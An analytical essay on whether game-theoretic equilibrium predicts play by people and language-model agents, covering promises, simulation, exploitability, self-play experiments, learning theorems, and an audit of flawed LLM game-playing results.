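It is an equilibrium for both players to play A, and another for both to play B, which they both prefer. But a player who intends to play A also wants the other to play B, since that raises their own payoff from 7 to 8. Each player therefore has a reason to promise to play B regardless of what they plan to do, so Aumann concluded that the promise carries no information. The promise would have to be quite informative to justify playing B, which is worthwhile only if the other player will play B with a probability of at least seven eighths.

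Charness tested this on students in Barcelona, using three sets of payoffs, one of them Aumann's multiplied by ten. In each pair, one student sent a written message saying whether they intended to play A or B, and then both chose. With Aumann's payoffs, 89 of 90 messages announced B, and both students then played B in 77 of those 89 cases. Without messages, both played B in only 17% of pairs. The students did not feel bound by messages as such, since in a prisoner's dilemma senders announced cooperation 79% of the time but only 10% of all choices were cooperative. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, behaviour was closer to Aumann's prediction.

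Clark and colleagues had earlier found more support for Aumann in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997), where both players sent messages. By Charness's account, when both subjects had announced B, they played it only 50% of the time in a game like Aumann's, but 96% of the time in a game where a player choosing A gained nothing from the other's choosing B. The second game was also slightly less risky, since B was worth playing if the other player had an 80% chance of choosing it, rather than 87.5%, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap.

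People often keep agreements to play an equilibrium, though this depends on trust and on when they make the promise, as well as on the payoffs. Whether language models keep such agreements is a separate empirical question.

The philosopher Mathias Risse has argued that an agreement can also be self-enforcing without being an equilibrium. In an example that Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen take from Risse, two players agree on an outcome that gives each of them 3. Either could get 4 by breaking the agreement alone, leaving the other with 2, but if both break it they get nothing. Keeping the agreement guarantees at least 2, and Risse thinks this security, together with the fact that they agreed, may reassure both players. But the agreement would be unreliable. If *p* is the probability that the other player keeps it, the expected payoff is 2 + *p* from keeping it and 4*p* from breaking it. Breaking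 it is therefore better whenever *p* is above two thirds, and the advantage grows as the players trust each other more.

Agreements help least with mixed strategies. Suppose Row has agreed to choose by coin toss in matching pennies, and the coin lands on Tails. If Column is mixing as agreed, Heads would give Row the same expected payoff as Tails, so Row has no reason to follow the coin toss.

### Imagining oneself in the other player's place

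Players who cannot talk might still work out each other's choices by imagining themselves in the other's position. Row imagines being Column, works out what Column would do, and plays a best response. In 1984 the economist David Pearce described this as the most sweeping argument for Nash equilibrium, and perhaps the one most often invoked.

Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen report a formal version by Hans Jørgen Jacobsen. A player imagines being in each player's position, chooses rationally in both, and assumes that the opponent would make the same choice in the same position. The two strategies the player imagines must then form an equilibrium. Each player therefore expects an equilibrium, but if the game has several, the players may expect different ones. In a stag hunt, for example, one player may expect both to hunt stag while the other expects both to hunt hare.

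Isaac Levi objected that players cannot predict their own choices while they are still deliberating, since there would then be nothing left to decide. But players would have to predict their own choices to simulate an opponent who is trying to predict them.

Software agents can simulate each other literally. A program could give Row's model a tool that runs a copy of Column's model on Column's prompt, which would make Levi's objection less pressing. If Column's model had no such tool, the copy would reveal Column's probabilities accurately. If it did, each simulation would have to contain another, and the programmer would have to stop the regress at some point. Asking a model what it would do in Column's position is less reliable, because that question is a different prompt from Column's and may produce a different answer.

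Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen conclude that payoffs alone provide no general justification for equilibrium play in one-shot games with simultaneous moves. Equilibrium play is still justified in games that players can solve by eliminating dominated actions. In other games, something outside the payoff table, such as a label that stands out or a shared history, may point to one equilibrium, and players who meet repeatedly may learn to play one.

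### Safety and exploitability

A better argument for advising players to use an equilibrium strategy applies to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent, so the player doesn't need to know what the opponent will do.

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, equilibrium play scores 0 on average. The *exploitability* of a strategy is the most an opponent could score against it on average, minus what the opponent would score in equilibrium. It is zero for the equilibrium strategy.

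Suppose an opponent plays Rock 50% of the time and Paper and Scissors 25% each. Paper beats Rock half the time and loses to Scissors a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average. Rock earns 0 and Scissors −0.25. The opponent's exploitability is therefore 0.25, which a player can earn by always playing Paper, while equilibrium play still earns 0. Equilibrium play is safe, but it is not the best choice against an opponent with a known weakness.

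Always playing Paper is maximally exploitable, because an opponent who notices can switch to Scissors and win every time. If the probability that the opponent has already switched is *c*, Paper earns 0.25(1 − *c*) − *c*, which is positive only when *c* is below 0.2. A compromise is to play Paper with probability *a* and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. This earns 0.25*a* against the weak opponent but has an exploitability of *a*, so each unit of expected gain comes with four units of possible loss.

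Whether a player should play an equilibrium strategy depends on what the player knows about the opponent and how well the opponent can adapt. Caution may be warranted for a language model in commercial use, since anyone with access to the same model and a good guess at its prompt can query it thousands of times to learn its habits. Equilibrium can be a useful guide even in games too large to solve. Shoham and colleagues note that approximate equilibria of simplified versions of poker have helped programmers build effective players.

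The guarantee does not extend to non-zero-sum games. In the unequal game of matching pennies, Row's equilibrium strategy is to play Heads half the time, which earns 0.8 on average if Column also plays its equilibrium strategy. If Column always plays Tails, Row averages only 0.5. Row could guarantee an average of 0.8 by playing Heads 20% of the time, which earns 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 against Heads and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 against Tails. A cautious Row player therefore has a reason not to play the equilibrium strategy, which has the same average payoff when Column plays its equilibrium strategy but does not guarantee it otherwise.

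### Cooperating with a copy

The case for equilibrium looks much stronger in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is better whatever the other player does, so players need no knowledge of each other. Some people still think that rational players should cooperate if they are sufficiently alike. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality. Two players who know they reason identically can rule out the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so each should cooperate. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with a twin who is an atom-by-atom replica of the player.

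The reply is the ordinary dominance argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives step by step. The similarity between the players doesn't affect this argument, because a player's choice does not cause the twin's choice.

The two sides calculate expected payoffs differently. In the earlier table, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. On the evidential view, the player's choice is evidence about what the copy will do. If the player thinks the copy will match their choice with probability *r*, whichever choice it is, they expect 2*r* from cooperating and *r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − 2*r* from defecting, so cooperating is better if *r* is above 0.75. On the causal view, the copy cooperates with some probability *q* that the player cannot affect. Cooperating is then worth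 2*q* and defecting 1 + 2*q*, so defecting is better by 1 whatever *q* is.

Philosophers have the same dispute over Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take only a closed box or also take a small prize on the table. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in the box only if it predicted that the player would leave the small one. David Lewis showed that taking only the box corresponds to cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas* (2022) uses this link to argue for the causal view in a single round and for cooperation when the game repeats indefinitely.

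Copies of a language model fit the argument less well than the twin does, because the program draws their replies separately. If each copy independently cooperates with probability 0.65, their choices match only about 55% of the time. The developer's position is clearer than the model's, because a developer who writes one prompt for both copies causes both choices. If the developer wants the highest total payoff, the prompt should tell the copies to cooperate. But this is one person's decision rather than a game between two players, so it does not refute the dominance argument.

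### Thirteen models against their copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models play against copies of themselves. They ran two hosted models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and eleven open-weight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Each model played one-shot games without communication. The prompt described the other player as the same model, showed the payoffs and instructed the model to maximize its own reward. The model replied with a probability for each action, and the researchers used these probabilities to calculate the copies' expected joint payoff. They also rotated the action labels so that a preference for whichever action came first would not look like coordination.

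The score *s* compares the joint payoff *a* with the best joint payoff in the table (*O*), the worst joint payoff in the table (*W*), and the joint payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium (*N*). An equilibrium is symmetric if both players use the same strategy.

- If *a* is at least *N*, then *s* = (*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*).
- If *a* is below *N*, then *s* = (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*).

A score of 1 is thus the best joint outcome, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 the worst outcome. Gemini scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna and the open-weight models did as follows:

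| Game | GPT-5.6 Luna | Open-weight models | Is the best joint outcome an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination (match) | 0.86 to 1.00 | The best approach the hosted models | Yes |
| Stag hunt | 0.86 to 1.00 | Two at 0.7 to 0.9 | Yes |
| Anti-coordination (differ) | 0.86 to 1.00 | Several below −0.5 | Yes |
| Chicken (hold firm or yield) | 0.86 to 1.00 | −0.21 to 0.76, most near 0 | Depends on the payoffs |
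| Battle of the sexes (match, but each prefers a different match) | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mixed, as low as −0.88 | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.47 to 0.60 | Most between 0.2 and 0.65 | No |
| Public goods | 0.47 to 0.60 | Two at 0.7 to 0.9 | No, if contributing costs a player more than it returns |

The last column matters because a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the models did better than every equilibrium. In the stag hunt from earlier, two hare hunters get 2 between them, as do two hunters who play the mixed equilibrium, so *N* is 2. Two stag hunters get 4 and score 1, but hunting stag together is also a Nash equilibrium. In the paper's opening illustration, two agents who both choose A earn 3 and 2, compared with 1.2 each in the mixed equilibrium, but both choosing A is an equilibrium too. In such games the score measures whether copies find a *good* equilibrium, not whether they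 depart from equilibrium. That is still useful to know, because equilibrium theory by itself doesn't explain how they would find a good one.

GPT-5.6 Luna's success at anti-coordination needs a different explanation. In a game with two actions, two copies that receive identical prompts and draw their actions independently can differ at most half the time, which is no better than the mixed equilibrium. To score 0.86 or more, the copies must have responded to some difference between their prompts. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the players have no index to break the tie, but they also report querying the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. Those roles could work like the coin in a correlated equilibrium if, say, both copies expected Player 1 to take the first action. Many of the smaller models evidently used no such cue and chose the same action as their copy.

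Coordination was also much harder in larger groups. The researchers ran games between two teams of two or three copies only on the open-weight models. When each player had two actions, every model scored above zero in just one type of game. With three actions, most models scored below zero in nearly every type.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a positive score shows a real departure from equilibrium, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier, two copies that each cooperate with probability *c* have a joint payoff of 2 + 2*c*, so their score is *c*. On that scale, GPT-5.6 Luna put roughly half its probability on cooperation. Mistaken beliefs about the other player cannot explain this, since defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The models may have reasoned superrationally, as Sinishaw and colleagues suggest, but they may also have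 given weight to the joint payoff despite the instruction, or failed to recognize that defection dominates. An experimenter could start to separate these explanations by repeating the games with a prompt that describes the other player as a different model. If cooperation stayed the same, the models' belief that they faced a copy would not explain it.

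## Whether agents that learn will arrive at an equilibrium

Agents might also reach an equilibrium without reasoning their way to it. If they keep adjusting to what others do, they may end up where nobody can gain by adjusting further. They wouldn't need to know each other's payoffs or beliefs to get there. But they may never stop adjusting, or they may settle at any of several very different equilibria.

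John Nash gave an interpretation of this kind in his 1950 doctoral thesis. Each role in a game has a large population of players, who meet opponents at random and gradually learn which actions give the highest payoffs. A mixed strategy then describes the proportions of a population that choose each action, so no individual player has to randomize. In the unequal game of matching pennies, half of the Row players and a fifth of the Column players would choose Heads.

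If more than a fifth of the Column players chose Heads, Row players would do better with Heads than with Tails, so more of them would switch to Heads. Column players would then do better with Tails. The proportions can settle only at the equilibrium, but they may keep circling it instead, because each population's adjustment gives the other a reason to adjust.

A language model's weights don't change between conversations unless its developer retrains it, so a population of copies would not adapt in this way by itself. But a model can respond to a record of earlier rounds in its prompt, so the most relevant theorems are about players who meet the same opponent repeatedly.

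### Learning with a grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players in an infinitely repeated game. Each player starts with beliefs that assign probabilities to the strategies the opponent might be following. After every round, the player updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which favours the strategies that made the observed action likely. Each player chooses a best response to these beliefs. Players know their own payoffs but need not know anyone else's.

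The theorem requires each player's belief to contain a *grain of truth*. With two players, Kalai and Lehrer define this to mean that each player assigns a positive probability to the strategy the other has actually chosen. Both players will then eventually predict the future course of play accurately, and their play will come to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Levy (2015) proved in *Limits to Rational Learning* that play may still stay far from every exact equilibrium.

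The grain can be very small. Suppose Row is 99% sure that Column chooses its move by coin toss in every round of a prisoner's dilemma. Row gives the remaining 1% to the truth, which is that Column will cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. If Row is patient enough to find out by cooperating, each round in which Column cooperates doubles the odds in favour of the true rule. After ten such rounds, Row considers it 91% likely. If Row had started by giving the true rule zero probability, no amount of evidence would have raised it.

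Row still knows nothing about how Column would react to a defection, because Row has never defected. A Column player who cooperated unconditionally would have produced the same record. Players in this theory learn to predict what will happen, but they don't necessarily learn the opponent's whole strategy.

This works even when the opponent is also learning and its play changes as it learns. Kang argues that each player has to learn the opponent's rule for responding to any history of play, and that an opponent who learns still follows such a rule. The opponent's initial beliefs and method of updating determine the rule from the start. The grain of truth assumption must then cover the opponent's way of learning, which makes it harder to satisfy.

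This assumption is demanding because, even with two actions, an infinitely repeated game has uncountably many strategies, and no belief can give positive probability to more than countably many of them. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, describes the grain of truth as essentially a weaker form of the coordination in beliefs that equilibrium requires. Without it, or some other structure, Bayesian learners are "liable to spend eternity in disequilibrium". The theorem therefore explains how players whose beliefs are already somewhat compatible come to agree, but not why their beliefs were compatible in the first place.

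### Nachbar's impossibility result and Norman's reply

Players may not be able to get around this by considering only a reasonable set of strategies. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) proved that for a large class of games, no beliefs can meet three conditions together. Learnability requires that players can learn to predict any play that strategies in the set produce. Consistency requires that the set contain a best response to each player's beliefs. Diversity requires that the set be varied enough that coordination isn't assumed in advance.

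Norman illustrates the conflict with a game in which each player wants to choose a different action from the other. Suppose each is certain that the other plays Heads with some fixed probability in every round. If one player follows a rule of this kind, always playing Heads, and the opponent does the same, the player will learn this and should then switch to Tails. Always playing Heads was therefore not a best response in every situation that the player could learn about. Every rule of this kind has such an opponent, which Nachbar calls an "evil twin". Players who respond well to their beliefs will therefore use other kinds of strategy, which each was certain the other would never do.

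Norman replies that the evil twin in this game also harms itself. If both players always choose Heads, both do badly in every round, and players who responded well to what they had learned would not keep choosing it. Norman therefore requires players to learn only the course of play that their own optimal choices produce, and proves that this is enough for play to approach an equilibrium. This requirement removes the conflict in many coordination games.

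The problem remains in matching pennies. If Row always plays Heads, a Column player who always plays Tails wins every time, so Row can't dismiss this opponent as irrational. Norman associates the remaining failures with equilibria that require players to randomize. The learning argument is therefore weakest for predictions like the running example, that Row will play Heads half the time.

### Kang's theorem for language-model agents

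Kang extends Norman's approach to language models. Kalai and Lehrer's players always choose an exact best response to their beliefs. Kang considers this unrealistic for a model whose replies are random draws, and assumes a procedure called *posterior sampling* instead. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It updates its probabilities for a finite menu of strategies that the opponent might be following.
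2. It draws one strategy from the menu at random, according to those probabilities.
3. It chooses a best response to that strategy, as if it were certain.

If an agent playing a single round of the stag hunt thinks there is a 60% chance that its opponent will hunt stag, hunting stag is worth 1.2 on average and hunting hare is worth 1. An exact best responder therefore always hunts stag. A posterior sampler hunts stag only 60% of the time and averages 1.12, a loss of 0.08. If the agent becomes 99% sure that its opponent will hunt stag, the loss shrinks to about 0.01. Kang proves that in general, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the loss is at most the probability that two separate draws from the agent's beliefs would give different strategies, so the randomness matters little once the agent is nearly certain.

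The result for these agents depends on four conditions:

Condition 1: Each agent's menu includes the strategy that the opponent is actually following and gives it positive probability.

The second condition is that, as play continues, the agent's probabilities concentrate on that strategy, or on others that would give the agent the same payoffs whatever it did next.

Condition 3: The agent carries out the plan that it has selected.

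Condition 4: The game is outside a class that Norman calls MM\*.

Under these conditions, play will almost certainly become *weakly close* to a Nash equilibrium and stay so, though Kang sets no limit on how long this takes. Weak closeness allows two kinds of error, each no larger than some small number ε. First, the equilibrium may be approximate, so a player might gain up to ε by deviating, again with payoffs between 0 and 1. Second, actual play may differ somewhat from play in that equilibrium. This difference is a weighted sum of the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any event within the next round, the largest gap for events within the next two rounds, and so on, with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

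Distant rounds add very little to this sum. If actual play matches an equilibrium for seven rounds and then has nothing in common with it, the distance is 1/128, or about 0.008, which is within the limit of ε = 0.01. Play may also resemble different equilibria at different dates.

Condition 4 excludes games in MM\*. Suppose a player openly commits to one action and the opponent chooses a best response. A game is in MM\* if, for every player, the best such commitment earns less than the lowest payoff to which the opponent could hold them. In the unequal game of matching pennies, Row gets 0 from committing to either action, but Column can't hold Row's average below 0.8. Column also gets 0 from committing, but Row can't hold Column's average below 0.5. This running example is therefore in MM\*, and Kang's theorem does not apply to it.

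Kang explains the condition as leaving out games with no pure equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors, but it does not leave out all of them. Suppose a tax inspector gets 3 for auditing an honest taxpayer, 4 for not auditing an honest one, 1 for auditing a cheat and 0 for not auditing a cheat. The taxpayer prefers to cheat if there is no audit and to be honest if there is one. This game has no pure equilibrium. But an inspector who commits to auditing gets 3, because the taxpayer then stays honest, while the lowest payoff the taxpayer could force on the inspector is 1. The game is therefore outside MM\*, and the condition does not exclude it.

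Condition 1 is harder to satisfy than it looks. Kang checks it for menus of eight simple rules per player, such as always defecting, alternating, and cooperating until the other player defects. The check assumes that the opponent follows the equilibrium rule on the menu. But if both agents use posterior sampling, each follows a more complicated rule that isn't on the menu. It starts out unsure, draws a rule from the menu, responds to it, updates and draws again. Such agents may still converge, but Kang's check doesn't show that the theorem applies to them. This is the grain of truth problem, which arises here because a short menu is unlikely to include another learner's method of learning.

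Kang also proves a weaker result for agents that predict only the opponent's next action and choose the best reply to it. If their predictions become accurate, such agents end up playing an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round. In a prisoner's dilemma, both defect, because an agent that looks only one round ahead has no reason to protect future cooperation.

### Experiments with Qwen 3.5-27B

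Kang tested these ideas by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model from Alibaba, play each other. Three kinds of agent used the same model. The *base* agent chose an action directly, with the model's built-in reasoning switched off. The *one-step* agent first predicted the other player's next action and then chose its own. The *posterior-sampling* agent followed the procedure in the theorem.

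The five games were a battle of the sexes, a prisoner's dilemma, a promotion game, a Samaritan game and a lemons game. In the promotion game, two brands earn most by taking turns to offer discounts. In the Samaritan game, a helper wants a recipient to work, but the recipient would rather shirk and still be helped. In the lemons game, a seller chooses between high and low quality while a buyer decides whether to buy. Each pair played at least 200 rounds, and from then on the game had a 0.75 probability of continuing after each round. Kang ran each combination of game and agent 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

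The first score counted a round as a success if the players' actions were part of either an equilibrium of the one-shot game or a cooperative path that Kang had specified. All three agents scored 100% in every game, except that the base agent scored 0% in the lemons game. The test is lenient, since in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both mutual defection and mutual cooperation count, so two players tossing coins would score 50%.

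For the second score, the prompt described a particular cooperative strategy and told the agent to "strongly expect" the other player to follow it. Only rounds on that cooperative path counted. The posterior-sampling agent scored 99.5% or 100% in every game, while the other two agents scored 0% in all five. Kang then repeated the test without showing the agents the payoffs, so that each had to learn its own from noisy observations. The scores for the cooperative path were as follows:

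| Game | Base | One-step | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promotion | 0.0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Samaritan | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Lemons | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

Kang attributes the difference between the agents to their ability to take the future into account. This explanation fits the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation makes sense only if it affects later rounds, but not the battle of the sexes. Both players in that game want to match, so a one-step agent that expected the other to follow the suggested path would follow it too, even without considering the future. Kang's calculations confirm that the path requires no patience. The one-step agent's 0% score with known payoffs must therefore have another cause, such as failing to act on the hint in the prompt, and the same cause may have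 contributed to its scores in the other games.

### Whether this tests off-the-shelf models

Kang concludes that off-the-shelf reasoning agents can reach stable play without further training, but the successful agent was mostly ordinary software. Qwen's only task in each round was to choose a label for the opponent's strategy from a list. The software then simulated how each of its candidate strategies would do against the labelled strategy and played the action prescribed by the best candidate. When the payoffs were unknown, the software also estimated them statistically.

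In the test with known payoffs, the prompt included the label Qwen should expect. A program that always returned that label, without using the model, might well have scored as highly. Kang's software has a mode that infers the opponent's strategy by direct calculation, without calling a model. Comparing Qwen's results with results from that mode would show what Qwen contributed.

The experiments also leave out a model that reasons at length and then chooses its own action, though this is the most natural candidate for an off-the-shelf reasoning agent. The base agent could not do this because Kang suppressed its reasoning, and the one-step agent was built on the base agent. Kang acknowledges that off-the-shelf models often failed to reach the predicted equilibria in earlier experiments.

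Self-play makes the test even easier because both copies had the same kind of menu and received matching hints about what to expect, so their beliefs were compatible before the first round. Companies that deploy agents independently couldn't count on that compatibility. A harder test would pair agents with different models and menus, and would include opponents whose strategies were not on any agent's menu.

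Kang describes a control in which the players know which round is last. Constant cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is then no longer an equilibrium, so agents that understood the incentives should behave differently. The published tables contain no results for this control. The experiments do show that a program built around posterior sampling can keep two copies of a model cooperating when the prompt steers them towards cooperation.

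### Why convergence predicts little in a repeated game

Even if agents were certain to converge, we often could not predict what they would do, because a repeated game can have many equilibria. An example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The discount factor δ is again the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round.

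Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good, as in the earlier example of a repeated game. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ) and defecting at once is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.5. The threat of permanent retaliation is credible because once both players expect defection, each does best by defecting.

Constant defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. A player who cooperated for one round would get 0 instead of 1 without changing later play. At δ = 0.75, cooperation is worth 12 to each player and constant defection is worth 4. A theory that predicts only convergence to equilibrium is consistent with both outcomes.

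There are many possibilities in between. For example, the players could take turns defecting while the other cooperates, again with permanent defection as the penalty for breaking the pattern. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now, 5 in the next round, and so on alternately, which is worth 5δ/(1 − δ²). Refusing is worth 1/(1 − δ), so taking turns is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.25. The players cooperate in 100% of their individual choices in the equilibrium where both always cooperate, 50% when they take turns, and 0% when both always defect.

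Weak closeness makes the prediction even less restrictive. At δ = 0.9, any fixed sequence of seven rounds can open an equilibrium if the players always cooperate afterwards and punish any departure with permanent defection. Even a player who must cooperate for seven rounds against a defector does better by complying, because the later cooperation is worth about 14.3 at the outset, compared with 10 from defecting at once. With a tolerance of 0.01, therefore, no fixed pattern of play over seven rounds would contradict the claim that the agents had converged. A smaller tolerance covers more rounds and rules out more behavior, such as cooperating indefinitely with a player who always defects.

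Kang's results show the same problem in practice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the base agents and the posterior-sampling agents both scored 100% for playing some equilibrium. Kang thinks the base agents mostly settled on the one-shot equilibrium, which is mutual defection. With a hint in the prompt, the posterior-sampling agents cooperated in 99.5% of the scored rounds. The model and the payoffs were the same, and both outcomes are consistent with equilibrium. An observer would have needed to know the prompt and the program around the model to predict which outcome would occur.

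## Making an equilibrium prediction testable

To predict what language models will do in a game, a researcher combines the claim that they play an equilibrium with several assumptions about the experiment. If the prediction fails, any part of this bundle may be at fault. In the unequal game of matching pennies, the prediction that Row will play Heads half the time rests on at least six assumptions:

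1. The models pursue the stated payoffs.
2. They have understood the rules and the payoff table.
3. They believe what the researcher supposes they believe, for instance that the other participant exists and sees the same payoffs.
4. They expect the game to last as long as the researcher supposes, which here means one round.
5. The researcher has calculated the right equilibrium for the game in the prompt.
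6. The recorded actions are the ones the models chose.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that models play equilibria, and that each of the prediction's six other assumptions independently has a 90% chance of being true. There is then a 47% chance that at least one of these assumptions is false. If the prediction fails whenever equilibrium play or any of the assumptions is false, a failure should lower the researcher's confidence in equilibrium play only to 32%. If each assumption had a 99% chance of being true, the same failure should lower it to about 6%. Experimental controls make the assumptions more likely to be true, so a failure counts more against equilibrium play.

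### Redescribing the game after a failure

A defender of equilibrium can always blame a failed prediction on the first assumption. As calculated earlier, Row's rate of 72% fits an equilibrium if Column values each unit that Row earns at about 0.17 units of its own. The economist Ken Binmore acknowledged this problem for backward induction, which solves a game from its last move to its first. He wrote that any behaviour is compatible with it "if we are allowed to fill in the payoffs after the event" (quoted in Lehtinen, 2011, *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*).

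Redescribing a game is sometimes legitimate, because payoffs should include everything that motivates a player and the original description may have been wrong. But as Lehtinen points out, if researchers infer the payoffs from people's choices by assuming that the theory is right, they cannot then use the same choices to test the theory.

A redescribed game can still be tested on new data. Suppose the researcher changes Row's prize for matching on Heads but leaves everything else alone. If Row cares only about its own earnings, each value of Column's concern for Row gives a different set of predictions for how often Row plays Heads:

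| Row's prize | No concern | Weight of 0.17 | Weight of 0.086 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 72% | 58% |
| 9 | 50% | 100% | 80% |

With a weight of 0.17 and a prize of 9, Row's winning the prize is worth about 1.5 to Column, so Column would rather let Row win than win 1 for itself. Both players therefore always choose Heads. If Row in fact chose Heads 80% of the time at this prize, the defender could reduce the weight to 0.086, but that weight gives the wrong rate for a prize of 4. Binmore makes a similar demand of economists who attribute cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma to concern for others. He argues that preferences fitted to inexperienced subjects will not predict how the same people play once they have experience.

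Researchers can also measure the weight outside the game by asking Column's model to choose between 1 unit for itself and some larger amount for the other participant. A model with a weight of 0.17 should start giving up its own unit when the other amount reaches about 5.9. If researchers measure the weight before calculating the equilibrium, they have no payoffs left to adjust afterwards.

Weibull recommends this order for experiments on people, but warns that subjects may misreport their preferences if they expect their opponents to learn them. This is less of a problem for a language model in a fresh conversation, which has no information about a later game unless the prompt mentions one. However, a model may respond differently to a question about its preferences than to the game itself, so the researcher needs to check that its answers are consistent across several wordings.

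Preferences may also depend on how an outcome came about. Weibull cites evidence that people are more willing to accept a small share of some money if the proposer's only alternative was less generous. Asking subjects only about amounts of money would then be a mistake, so Weibull would have them rank whole sequences of moves. The philosopher Francesco Guala has argued that payoffs cannot represent this kind of reciprocity, because the kindness of an action depends on what else the player could have done. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, if he is right, game theory is testable after all, and evidence that people reciprocate counts against it.

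Researchers also need to measure beliefs separately. They can ask Row's model how likely Column is to play Heads, or try to infer its belief from the network's internal representations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) took the second approach, using representations recorded as models chose an action to study what they had inferred about the opponent's strategy. Suppose Row believes Column plays Heads 35% of the time, but the true rate is 20%. Under that belief, Row's expected payoff is 1.4 from Heads and 0.65 from Tails, so a Row player that always chooses Heads is responding correctly to a false belief. Researchers could not distinguish this from an error in reasoning by looking only at Row's choices.

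Fixing predictions in advance prevents a researcher from choosing the most convenient explanation after seeing the results. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) compared twelve open-weight models with published results on people. About three hours before the first run, he published a plan with the main outcomes to be measured, the margins of agreement and the analysis code. He discloses that the plan did not include the scale he later used to grade the findings. A plan for testing an equilibrium prediction should also include the exact prompt, the equilibrium of the game in that prompt, and a rule for discarding replies.

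### The audit by Pechon-Elkins and Chun

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found several of these problems in their own work. In February 2026 they had seven models play 1,855 games of five kinds: a bluffing game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a word-matching game, a clue-giving game and a sealed-bid auction. They published the results, then checked them against the raw transcripts and withdrew many of their conclusions. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but the same errors could occur with any model.

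The bluffing game lasted ten rounds. In each round, both players received a private number from 1 to 6 and claimed to have that number or a higher one. Each player also set a threshold and challenged any claim that reached it. The player with the higher claim earned 3 points, and if the claims tied, each player earned 1. A player who caught a bluff gained 4 points, and the bluffer lost 4. A player who challenged an honest claim lost 2 points, and the honest player gained 2.

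In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated for a single round, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4 with equal probability, and everyone else is honest. A claim of 6 therefore comes from a real 6 twice as often as from a 1, so a third of these claims are bluffs. Challenging one earns 4 a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise, which averages zero, so the opponent is indifferent about challenging. The same holds for claims of 3, 4 and 5. Players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and no one else does, so the bluffing rate is two thirds among players with numbers from 1 to 3 and one third across all six numbers.

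The first release compared the bluffing rate of players holding 1 to 3 with its mistaken target of 0.340 and reported that the models converged to within 4% of it. The full records do show a rate of 0.344 in the last two rounds, but many of the recorded moves were not the models' choices. The program limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, including hidden reasoning. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking returned an empty reply in 1,274 of its 1,280 moves in this game, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did so in 1,101 of 1,280. Each time, the parser entered a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5 without warning, which counted as not bluffing. Without the empty replies, the rate in the last two rounds was 0.515. The prediction appeared to succeed because the faulty data happened to match the mistaken target.

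The same fault affected other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the parser recorded an empty reply as defection. It did this for 78% of Kimi K2's moves, and none of the six other models won or drew a game against it. The first release had credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing". In the auction, the parser replaced a missing bid with half the item's value to the bidder, which is the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer appeared to bid perfectly.

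Another problem was that the prompt for the prisoner's dilemma showed the number of the current round but not the total, which was always 15. But the first release compared the models with players who know which round is last, and who in equilibrium always defect. Players who expect a game to continue for long enough can cooperate in equilibrium, so the cooperation rate of 89% to 95% among real replies doesn't contradict equilibrium. (The bluffing game did show its length, with the words "Round n of 10".) In the clue-giving game, a message told both players that they earned a point for a certain result when only one of them did, so a model that believed the message would have misunderstood the scoring.

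Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tried three wordings of the bluffing game on two models, counting bluffs by players with numbers from 1 to 3:

| Wording | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original story | 8% | 59% |
| Formal description | 67% | 59% |
| Bare payoffs | 65% | 58% |

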